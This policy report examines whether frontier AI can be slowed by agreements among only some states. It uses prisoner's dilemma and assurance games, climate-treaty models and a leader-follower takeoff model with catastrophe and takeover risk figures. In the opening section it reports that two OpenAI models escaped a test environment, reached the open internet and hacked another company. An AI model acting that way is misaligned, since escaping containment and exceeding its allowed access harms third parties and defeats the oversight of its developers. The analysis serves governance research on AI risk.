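# Slowing frontier AI by agreement among only some states

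## What a slowdown by only some states would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the programs that build them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast the capabilities of these systems advance. Researchers and company leaders have proposed several international agreements to slow frontier AI, but they disagree about who has to take part: democracies alone, the United States and China, a group of middle powers, or every state. Most of the dispute is about what happens if an agreement binds only some of the states able to build frontier AI and the others carry on.

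Employees of the leading AI companies supported the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement published on July 28. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They warned that this automation could advance capabilities faster than anyone can learn to understand or control the results. They also wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

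The signers included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, head of safety and alignment work at Google. An early version of the list had 1,171 names, and by August 4 Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, put the number above 1,300. The timing helped, because a week before publication OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

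Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and found that they wanted the option of slowing later with a third party's backing, not an immediate pause. They did not agree on much else. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred planning to panicking. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development by September 12.

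People use "slowdown," "pacing" and "pause" loosely. In this report, a slowdown is anything from a modest delay to a full stop. Pacing is a slowdown that lets training continue but ties its speed to progress on safety. For instance, a developer might train its next model only after showing that it can monitor the present one. A pause stops capability advances for a set time or until some condition holds. OpenAI briefly paused its own model training after the July break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Two governments that agree on a pause have to establish whether anyone is still training. If they agree on pacing instead, they must also settle what counts as enough progress on safety.

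### Who is in, and why the others are out

The July signers did not name the states that should join their international effort. The smallest possible group is one state acting alone. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI capabilities and computing power, finds that US developers have built every frontier model since 2023. If the United States acted alone and all its developers slowed, the world's frontier would also slow until developers elsewhere reached it.

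A partial agreement leaves at least one relevant state outside. Its members could be the United States and other democracies, or middle powers (states with some AI capacity and real diplomatic weight, but no frontier program) acting without the United States or China. A deal between the United States and China would cover nearly all current frontier work, but it would still be partial because other states could host data centers or fund a program later. Only an agreement among all states would formally leave none outside.

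Outsiders, the states that an agreement does not bind, can be outside for different reasons. Sometimes the members exclude a state on purpose. No slowdown agreement of this sort exists yet, but US export controls on advanced AI chips treat China in much the same way, and Chinese buyers have still obtained chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. A state that could not get in by changing its behavior has little reason to restrain itself and good reason to evade the restrictions.

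A state that refuses to join an agreement poses a different problem from one that the members exclude. India declined to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, objecting that it permanently divided the world into states that could have nuclear weapons and states that could not, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device. The treaty's members wanted India to join. Members who want a state to join can improve the terms or make staying out less attractive, but neither makes sense toward a state they mean to exclude.

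A plan that begins with democracies, like the three steps Amodei has proposed, can treat an outside state as a future member. But if the founders agree to freeze each state's computing power at its level on the day it joins, a state that expects to join in two years would have reason to build as fast as it can until then. The promise of later entry could therefore speed up the program the agreement was meant to restrain, unless the founders set the newcomer's limit in advance.

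### Who has the computing power and the models

How much a state outside the agreement matters depends on what it could do alone, and the usual starting point for judging that is compute (the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI systems). Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI analysis reported by 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, so a US slowdown would depend largely on a few firms.

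China's share is harder to estimate, because the highest figure is more than three times the lowest, depending on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives the lowest figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, gives a higher one based on electrical power.

| What the estimate counts | China's share of the world total | Source |
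|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips | about 18% | 何 |
| Electrical power of AI computing | about 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Computing power acquired since 2022, including Chinese-made chips | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

Counting chips overstates China's computing power because its data centers rely more on weaker chips, and counting gigawatts overstates it because their hardware uses more electricity for the same work. The lowest figure understates it by leaving out smuggled chips. Chinese customers can also rent computing power in data centers abroad, which US rules generally permit and which Epoch AI leaves out of its smuggling estimates. Judging what China could do outside an agreement requires counting all the computing power its developers can get, whether owned, rented or smuggled,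 and no row in the table measures exactly that.

A European slowdown without the United States would barely affect frontier AI development, because Europe has much less compute to withhold. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. These counts must cover a narrower set of installations than Epoch AI's, since Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply about two million H100-equivalents for China alone. The ratio of about eleven to one between the United States and Europe is therefore more useful than the totals.

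Some governments would matter to an agreement more for their chip industries than for their own AI programs. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all of the compute behind leading models comes from chips made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan. MacroPolo credits TSMC with 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and only Samsung, in South Korea, can also make chips of the most advanced classes at scale. Both depend on ASML in the Netherlands, the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Two South Korean companies and one American company make the fast memory that AI chips need, and American companies supply key design software. An agreement that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would therefore cover most of the supply chain for new compute, even though only the United States has a frontier AI program.

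The US lead over China is smaller in models than in chips. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's composite index of many benchmarks. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a similar figure of about six and a half months, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and explains it. By this explanation, a US advantage of about 16 times in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese developers recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, China's speed depends partly on access to American models, and an agreement that changed this access would also change the lag.

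Other measures make the gap look smaller. In the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Stanford HAI gives Anthropic's best model 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba's 1,449. With that 54-point difference, voters would choose the leading model about 58 times in 100. But a voter with an everyday question may not notice an advantage that determines whether a system can do original research. Results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show how much the gap depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. But a joint US and British assessment, also relayed by Heffernan, found it well below the newest American models in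 cyber capabilities.

All of these estimates are also limited because they compare models the public can use. One of the two OpenAI systems in the July break-in was an internal prototype that, Nolan reports, the company never meant to release. A lead measured from releases can be much larger or smaller than the lead between the development programs themselves, which an agreement on a slowdown would have to govern.

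### What kind of contest it is

Axios described the position of the labs and countries as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. This would happen if the United States and China each believed that they could control very powerful AI and that whoever got it first would gain a lasting military advantage. The United States would gain most by racing if China slowed, and would have to race to avoid defeat if China raced. Chinese planners would reason the same way, so both states would race, although both would have preferred a joint slowdown.

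One change of belief produces a different game. Suppose both governments think that a hurried program would probably lose control of its own systems. Racing ahead of a rival that has stopped is then no prize, and each state's favorite outcome is that both slow down. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The two games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, here ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for one of the states:

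| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows, the rival races | 1 | 1 |

An assurance game can still end in a race, because slowing alone remains the worst result. If the ranks are treated as payoffs and *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better only if *p* is above 50%. If slowing alone would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 92%. Two governments that sincerely want a slowdown may therefore fail to get one because they lack confidence in each other.

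The security dilemma describes how that confidence erodes. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. A state arms only to protect itself, but its neighbor cannot be sure of that and arms in turn, which the first state takes as proof of hostility. In the AI version, the United States agrees to slow down but keeps building data centers as insurance against Chinese cheating. Planners in Beijing see capacity that could quickly return to training, so they build too. Chips make the problem worse than it is for many weapons, because the same data center can serve ordinary customers or train a frontier model, and the two uses look much alike from outside.

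The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right description. Axios reported that everyone may be safer slowing together and that anyone who slows alone risks defeat, but this is true in both columns of the table. Which game applies depends on whether a state would want to race if its rival had really stopped. Some of the July signers seem to have an assurance game in mind. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that coordination is necessary for survival, which makes winning alone worth little, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge helps players in an assurance game but does almost nothing in a prisoner's dilemma. In an argument for a joint pause that DigiconAsia summarizes, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that even well-meant restraint between the United States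 and China could break down if one side feared falling behind.

The effect of a partial agreement depends on which game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, an outsider will use the members' restraint to gain ground, so the members need either a lead long enough to absorb the loss or rewards and penalties large enough to change the outsider's choice. In an assurance game, the outsider might slow down voluntarily if it could see that the members had done so, and members who hide their programs from it lose that chance. In a security dilemma, the precautions that members take against an outsider, such as denying it chips, can provoke the race they fear. Washington and Beijing may also be in different games, and if either would rather race than accept even a joint slowdown, there is nothing to negotiate until its view changes. Gao, Schulman, Favaro and Clark all work for American companies,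 so their rankings are weak evidence of how Washington ranks these outcomes and weaker evidence of how Beijing does.

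## What the theory of clubs and treaties says about partial agreements

Economists worked out most of the theory of partial agreements while studying pollution treaties. Every state gains when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own. Cutting emissions is expensive, so each state would rather leave it to the others. A benefit that reaches everyone and is not used up when one state enjoys it is called a public good, and a state that enjoys it without contributing is free-riding. No court can make a sovereign state join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only if its members think they are better off inside it.

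A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, allowing for how the remaining members would react. It is externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. An agreement among all states is always externally stable because no state is left to join, so its survival depends on whether any member would do better by leaving.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) built both conditions into a model of how large a treaty can grow. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked version with ten identical states. Each state chooses how much pollution to abate, *q*. Each unit that any state abates is worth *b* to each of the ten. Abating *q* costs a state *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs it more than the one before.

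A state outside the treaty looks only at its own benefit. Another unit brings it *b* and costs it *cq*, so it stops at *q* = *b*/*c*. The members of a coalition of *k* states count the benefit to all *k* of them, so each member goes on to *q* = *kb*/*c*. Adding up *k* members and 10 − *k* outsiders gives total abatement of (*k*² − *k* + 10) *b*/*c*. Every state receives *b* times that total and pays its own costs, which leaves these payoffs, in units of *b*²/*c*:

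- each member gets *k*²/2 − *k* + 10
- each outsider gets *k*² − *k* + 9.5

Each state gets 9.5 if none cooperate and 50 if all ten do. The problem is that a member could leave and get the payoff of an outsider facing a coalition one state smaller.

| States in the coalition | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
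| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | none left | 81.5 |

The gain from leaving a coalition of *k* states simplifies to (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2. This is zero for a coalition of three and positive for any larger one (1.5 at four members and 31.5 at ten), so no coalition larger than three is internally stable. A coalition of two tends to grow, because a third state gets 11.5 whether it joins or not and, by assumption, an indifferent state joins. Growth stops at three because a fourth state would get 14 by joining and 15.5 by staying out.

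The members punish a state that leaves, but only mildly. When one of ten leaves, each of the other nine reduces its abatement by a tenth. Total abatement falls from 100 to 82, so the departing state loses 18 in benefits but saves 49.5 in abatement costs. The nine could threaten to stop abating altogether, but nobody would believe them, because carrying out the threat would hurt them too.

The total number of states does not affect the gain from leaving, so the limit would still be three among a hundred states. Among ten, a coalition of three captures only about 12% of what full cooperation would add. Other assumptions about costs and benefits change the limit, and in the FAO's comparison of four versions, the stable coalition ranges from no states to all of them. But when there are many states, a large coalition forms only if cooperation would gain them little. Barrett also modeled states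 that meet repeatedly and can renegotiate after a violation, and again found that treaties could do little.

The model predicts how many states will join, but not which ones. A state outside the three-member coalition gets 15.5 and a member gets 11.5, so every state would prefer that three others form it.

### What a tariff on outsiders changes

The punishments in Barrett's model are weak because members can only adjust their own abatement. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) proposed penalizing non-members through trade instead. A club gives its member states benefits that it withholds from outsiders. In Nordhaus's version, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, since its purpose is to make staying out expensive. Nordhaus favored small tariffs because he estimated that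 they leave the states imposing them slightly better off, which would give members a reason to carry out the threat.

He analyzed the choice facing the United States when the club's price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide and the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are net benefits in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
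|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the American gain in the second row comes from tariffs on countries still outside the club, so that part would disappear once every country had joined. After that, the cost of leaving would have to keep members in. Nordhaus estimated that leaving would cost the United States $10 billion a year if the tariff were 2% and every other region were a member.

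He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% was enough to bring in every region, and at $50 a tariff of about 5% achieved nearly all the benefit of full cooperation. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because the cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price while a given tariff does an outsider the same harm. An AI agreement with a fixed penalty would have the same problem. A threat strong enough to make an outsider accept a mild slowdown could fail to make it accept a pause.

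Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) dropped that assumption in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* and found that a club could still work. If the European Union and the United States founded it, they could bring in every other country at a carbon price of up to $53 a ton. With China as a third founder, the price could rise to $89, which would achieve 68% of the emissions cut that would be best for the world. Ordinary carbon border taxes, which outsiders cannot escape by joining a club, achieved 3.4% of that cut. Membership is universal in these results partly because the economists looked for the highest price that every country would accept. The difference between the founding groups is more informative, because it shows that a club's threat depends on how much of an outsider's trade its members control.

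Members could also pay outsiders to join, but Nordhaus thought payments would make a coalition less stable. Suppose three states share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the terms. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of those two more than 110 to switch sides, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. His model therefore allows no payments between states.

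### Treaties that wait for enough members

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty's obligations until a set number of states, or states with a set share of the activity, have ratified it. In the ten-state model, a clause requiring all ten to ratify reduces what a state gets by refusing from 81.5 to 9.5, because nobody is bound and the state no longer benefits from the efforts of the other nine. It would get 50 by ratifying.

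The difficulty comes when nine states have ratified and the tenth has not. The nine could drop the clause, go ahead without the tenth and get 41.5 each instead of 9.5. If the tenth state expects this, it will wait. A lower threshold makes the treaty easier to start but allows free riding. If the clause requires seven states, each of the seven gets 27.5 and each of the three outsiders gets 51.5, so states may compete to be among the three.

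Such a clause also protects rivals in an arms race from slowing alone, at least when they join. A government that ratifies while its rival refuses gives up nothing, because both keep racing. Ratifying is therefore the safe choice in an assurance game. It is also safe in a prisoner's dilemma, because refusing only keeps both sides in the race. The clause does not stop a state from ratifying and then cheating, so states face the temptation to race ahead when they decide whether to comply rather than whether to join.

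### What happened with ozone and climate

Governments have tried these devices on ozone depletion and climate change, which Barrett (1999) counts among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their basic form. The ozone treaty succeeded, but the first climate treaty with binding limits largely failed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy ozone. It could take effect only after at least 11 parties, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Members then had a year to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and the treaty provided for extending the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the ban by showing that it kept to the limits anyway. China and India stayed out at first, but joined in 1991 and 1992, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to help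 developing countries switch to other chemicals. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can begin with some states and end with all of them. It is weaker evidence for trade penalties, because members also offered money and chemical companies were developing affordable substitutes. The free-rider problem was also milder than usual, because US officials had estimated that cutting American use would be worth the cost even if no other country followed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls such states a privileged group, meaning they have the means and the motive to supply a public good whatever others do. Montreal's fund also counts against Nordhaus's worry about payments. It covered the costs of conversion, which is narrower than dividing a surplus in any way a majority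 likes.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had a participation threshold but no penalty for staying out. High-income countries agreed to cut their emissions to 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The treaty needed 55 ratifications, including industrialized states with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, with about 36%, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. The treaty then could not reach its threshold without Russia, which had 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization. A threshold can give the last state needed a great deal of bargaining power.

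Kyoto took effect in 2005 without the United States and without limits on China, which soon became the largest emitter. Canada withdrew in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) quotes Nordhaus's explanation that "there were no penalties for dropping out." In his simulations, too, the coalition collapsed every time he started with Kyoto's original members and no tariff.

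The threshold was also poorly chosen, because it measured past emissions within one group of states. An AI treaty could repeat the mistake if its threshold counted shares of present compute, because it might then take effect without a state that has little compute now but is building quickly.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that stricter limits would not have rescued Kyoto unless the treaty also enforced participation and compliance. He cautioned that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy, and he preferred separate agreements on individual gases. The counterpart for AI might be an agreement on one dangerous activity, such as fully automated AI research, rather than on all frontier development.

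### What kind of good a slowdown is

In these climate models, a ton of carbon does the same harm whoever emits it, so the benefit depends on the sum of everyone's cuts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) sets out two alternatives to this usual sum for other public goods. In the weakest-link case, written *X* = min *x*ᵢ, everyone receives only as much of the good as the smallest individual contribution. In the best-shot case, the largest contribution determines the amount.

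| Kind of good | What everyone gets | Example | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The sum of all contributions | Lower carbon emissions | As many as possible, large emitters above all |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | A dike around a shared island | Everyone |
| Best-shot | The largest contribution | The discovery of a vaccine | One capable state |

Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of public good in AI safety. Common standards for safety testing need contributions from many states. Basic safeguards are a weakest-link good, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best-shot good, because one success could serve the whole world.

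If one reckless developer can cause a global catastrophe, safety looks like a weakest-link good, and a partial agreement looks bad because the members' restraint is wasted if an outsider goes ahead and loses control of its systems. But free-riding is also much less attractive, because a state that neglects safety suffers the catastrophe along with its neighbors. Suppose identical states have the costs used above, but everyone's benefit is *b* times the smallest contribution. Each state then wants to contribute *b*/*c* if the others do, and that is also the best level for the group, so national and common interests no longer conflict.

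States can still all get stuck at a low level, because if the others contribute only half as much, a state gains nothing by contributing more than they do. The group is then in an assurance game. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the theory with players who contributed one after another. As the theory predicted, free-riding was least common for weakest-link goods and most common for best-shot goods. The experiments probably overstate how well states would do, because the players could see each other's contributions, while governments can't see each other's secret programs.

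States also differ in how much caution they want, and with a weakest-link good, the least careful state sets the level of safety for all. A government that thinks the danger is half as large as others do will choose half the precaution, and the others cannot make up for it by doing more. They would have to persuade or pay that government to be more careful, or stop it.

The strict weakest-link rule goes too far, however, because risks from separate programs accumulate. Suppose that two programs each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The world's chance of escaping both is 81%, or 90% if one program stops. If the other program is reckless and its risk is 50%, stopping the careful one raises the chance of escape only from 45% to 50%. A partial agreement still helps, but it helps less the more dangerous the outsider is. The number of states that most need to take part also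 matters. It is small now because frontier development is still concentrated in the United States, but it will grow as the ability to build dangerous systems spreads.

Even a catastrophe that everyone fears does not guarantee cooperation. Nordhaus considered a climate threshold beyond which every region suffers unlimited damage. If the regions are just below it, no single region would want to leave the agreement, because its departure would push them all past the threshold, but groups that join and leave together could still destabilize the agreement. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) models a tipping point that arrives at random, and in that model the threat increases free-riding and shrinks the coalition. Nobody knows at what capability AI would become uncontrollable, or whether it would at all, so the random model is probably the better guide where AI risks add up as emissions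 do.

On the best-shot view, one careful program could solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, so the priority would be to help that program succeed. Slowing it down might delay the solution. Other states would benefit only if the leading state shared what it found. Blomquist and colleagues point out that sharing is hard for rivals, since research that makes a system safer often also makes it more capable.

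Followers may also depend on the leader for their speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, which weakens as the gap closes. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and slows down too. If so, the leader's restraint would slow everyone, whatever the others had agreed. Climate agreements usually cause leakage instead, because when some countries burn less fuel, its price falls and others burn more. AI agreements can leak too, since developers can move to places with lighter rules. Whether a partial slowdown spreads or leaks depends on how much outsiders gain from copying the leader and how much they gain from attracting its people and investment.

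### Where the comparison with climate fails

The difference that most favors an AI agreement is the small number of players. Barrett's limit of three members is discouraging for a problem that involves nearly 200 states, but if only two or three states matter, all of them join under the same formula. Gan also expects cooperation to be easier when the players are few and the shared stake is large, and thinks a pause between two leading AI powers would meet both conditions. A treaty between the United States and China could therefore cover most of the problem with only two members. It would be harder to sustain if cheaper computing or better algorithms brought several more states to the frontier.

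AI also offers a prize for being first, which is absent from the climate models. In Barrett's example, the members of a coalition of three get 11.5, compared with 9.5 under no treaty, even though seven outsiders free-ride on them. Those outsiders take nothing from the members, but outsiders in a race for military or economic power might. Gan's illustrative payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma: each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, but if only one pauses, it gets 0.6 and its rival gets 3.2. A small coalition of the kind Barrett found harmless but ineffective could therefore be dangerous for its members in an AI race.

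The advantage a state could gain by defecting then matters more than the savings from free-riding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the renewed race. An agreement is more stable when that improvement is smaller. It is also more stable when it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more, because a state that abandons it gives up more safety. On this reasoning, a treaty with two members could fail if defecting would give one of them a decisive lead, and a treaty with more members could hold if none of them could gain much from a head start.

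States can also withhold what a rival needs to build AI. A climate club can't exclude outsiders from the benefits of a stable climate, so Nordhaus proposed penalizing them with tariffs. Knowledge about AI safety is similarly hard to withhold, but Blomquist and colleagues note that compute is excludable because its owners can refuse to supply it. A club that controls advanced chips can therefore penalize an outsider by withholding them, which directly slows its AI development even if it never joins, whereas a tariff does little for the climate if the country still refuses to join. But chipmakers lose sales, so members will keep withholding chips only while they value the delay more than the lost business.

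## How long a group can slow down while a rival does not

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that a Chinese project that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's rule may be too strict. It would limit a country with a six-month lead to a six-month stop, which is right only if the follower keeps the same speed after the leader stops. A follower that depends on the leader's discoveries would slow down too, and Gan's model can be used to calculate by how much.

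### A model of a leader and a follower

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries during a takeoff period, in which AI gradually takes over AI research. The period starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, using half of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers.

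Compute doubles every six months, even during a pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress, but better models also speed up research, so the same compute produces ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the start. The leader therefore needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and only three to cover the second.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Part of this danger comes from using a powerful model and accumulates each month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts both parts to about 36% of what they would have been at every later level of capability. In Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the chance of catastrophe at full speed is about 0.5% in the first month,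 while a month at the final rate of risk would carry a chance of about 70%. Pausing early therefore adds little danger, because the paused model is not very dangerous, and the knowledge gained reduces the much greater danger of the last months.

The inputs are illustrative. Many of the important ones come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal for US regulation from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In its example, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which strict regulation would cut to about 40%. The group also estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard AI is to align.

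The AI Futures Project's 40% figure was meant for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan instead used it to set the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Because Gan assumed this reduction, the model is no evidence that a year's pause would make AI much safer. It is more useful for showing how much of the benefit remains when a rival keeps going.

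### From a lead to a catch-up time

People normally measure a lead backward, as the time since the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Catch-up time is the forward-looking gap if the leader stops.

In Gan's model the follower advances by its own research, at speed *a*, and by diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's whole speed:

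d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

Starting from a gap of *G*₀, the gap left after *t* months is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower that had been keeping pace was moving at *a* + δ*G*₀ per month, so the lead was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀) months. The ratio of the catch-up time to the lead is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*, which depends only on *u*.

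If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The ratio is then 4.9 × 1.59/3.9, or about 2, so the follower takes about 12 months to close a six-month gap. The table shows how the gap changes in this example, where one unit is a month of progress at the speed both countries had before the halt.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Follower's speed |
|---|---|---|
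| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months. Closing the rest takes another six months because by then there is little left to copy.

Nobody has measured *u*. Gan inferred it from the lead and one-year catch-up time given by the AI Futures Project, and the result is sensitive to the lead. If catching up takes 12 months, 94% of the follower's progress must come from diffusion when the lead is four months, but only 58% when it is eight. In the full model, where progress accelerates, the figure is 81% for a six-month lead.

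### How slowly the leader can move

A leader that slows down without stopping may stay ahead indefinitely. If it advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves toward (*v* − *a*)/δ. The gap never reaches zero if *v* is at least *a*, but if *v* is smaller, the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader finishes the takeoff first.

In the example above, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's former speed. If the leader drops to half speed, it stays ahead, but its gap shrinks from 6 toward 2.2 and the catch-up time falls from 12 months toward about 7. A country can therefore keep its lead and still lose much of its time to react if something went wrong. If the leader drops to a tenth of its former speed, the follower passes it after about 16 months.

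In the full model, the leader can stay ahead while using very little of its compute for research. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. The leader can match that with about 0.86% of its compute, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed. But near this limit, the leader takes 47 months to finish, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. If the leader uses only 0.5% of its compute for research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

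### What a pause by one side achieves

In Gan's model, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29%, and one by both countries lowers it to 27%. Each country that pauses moves its research compute into safety work.

Adding the follower to the pause changes the risk by only two percentage points. Gan assumes that the follower poses no danger until it reaches the first milestone, and that the leader keeps accumulating chips during the pause. The leader therefore restarts with much more compute than it had before, pulls away again and finishes first. Of the 29% risk, 10 percentage points come from the follower and the rest from the leader.

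A mutual pause is better than a unilateral one mainly because it can last longer. The leader loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than 12 months. If both countries pause for 24 months, the risk falls to 7%, and if they pause for 36 months, it falls to 2.3%. Whether they could trust each other for that long is a separate problem.

All these results assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes the takeoff. Gan suggests that the winner might intervene defensively. But to end the danger from another country's program, the winner would have to stop that program or make it safe, and the other country might regard this as an attack. Gan also calculated what happens if each program remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff.

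| | Danger ends when the first country finishes | Danger lasts until each finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

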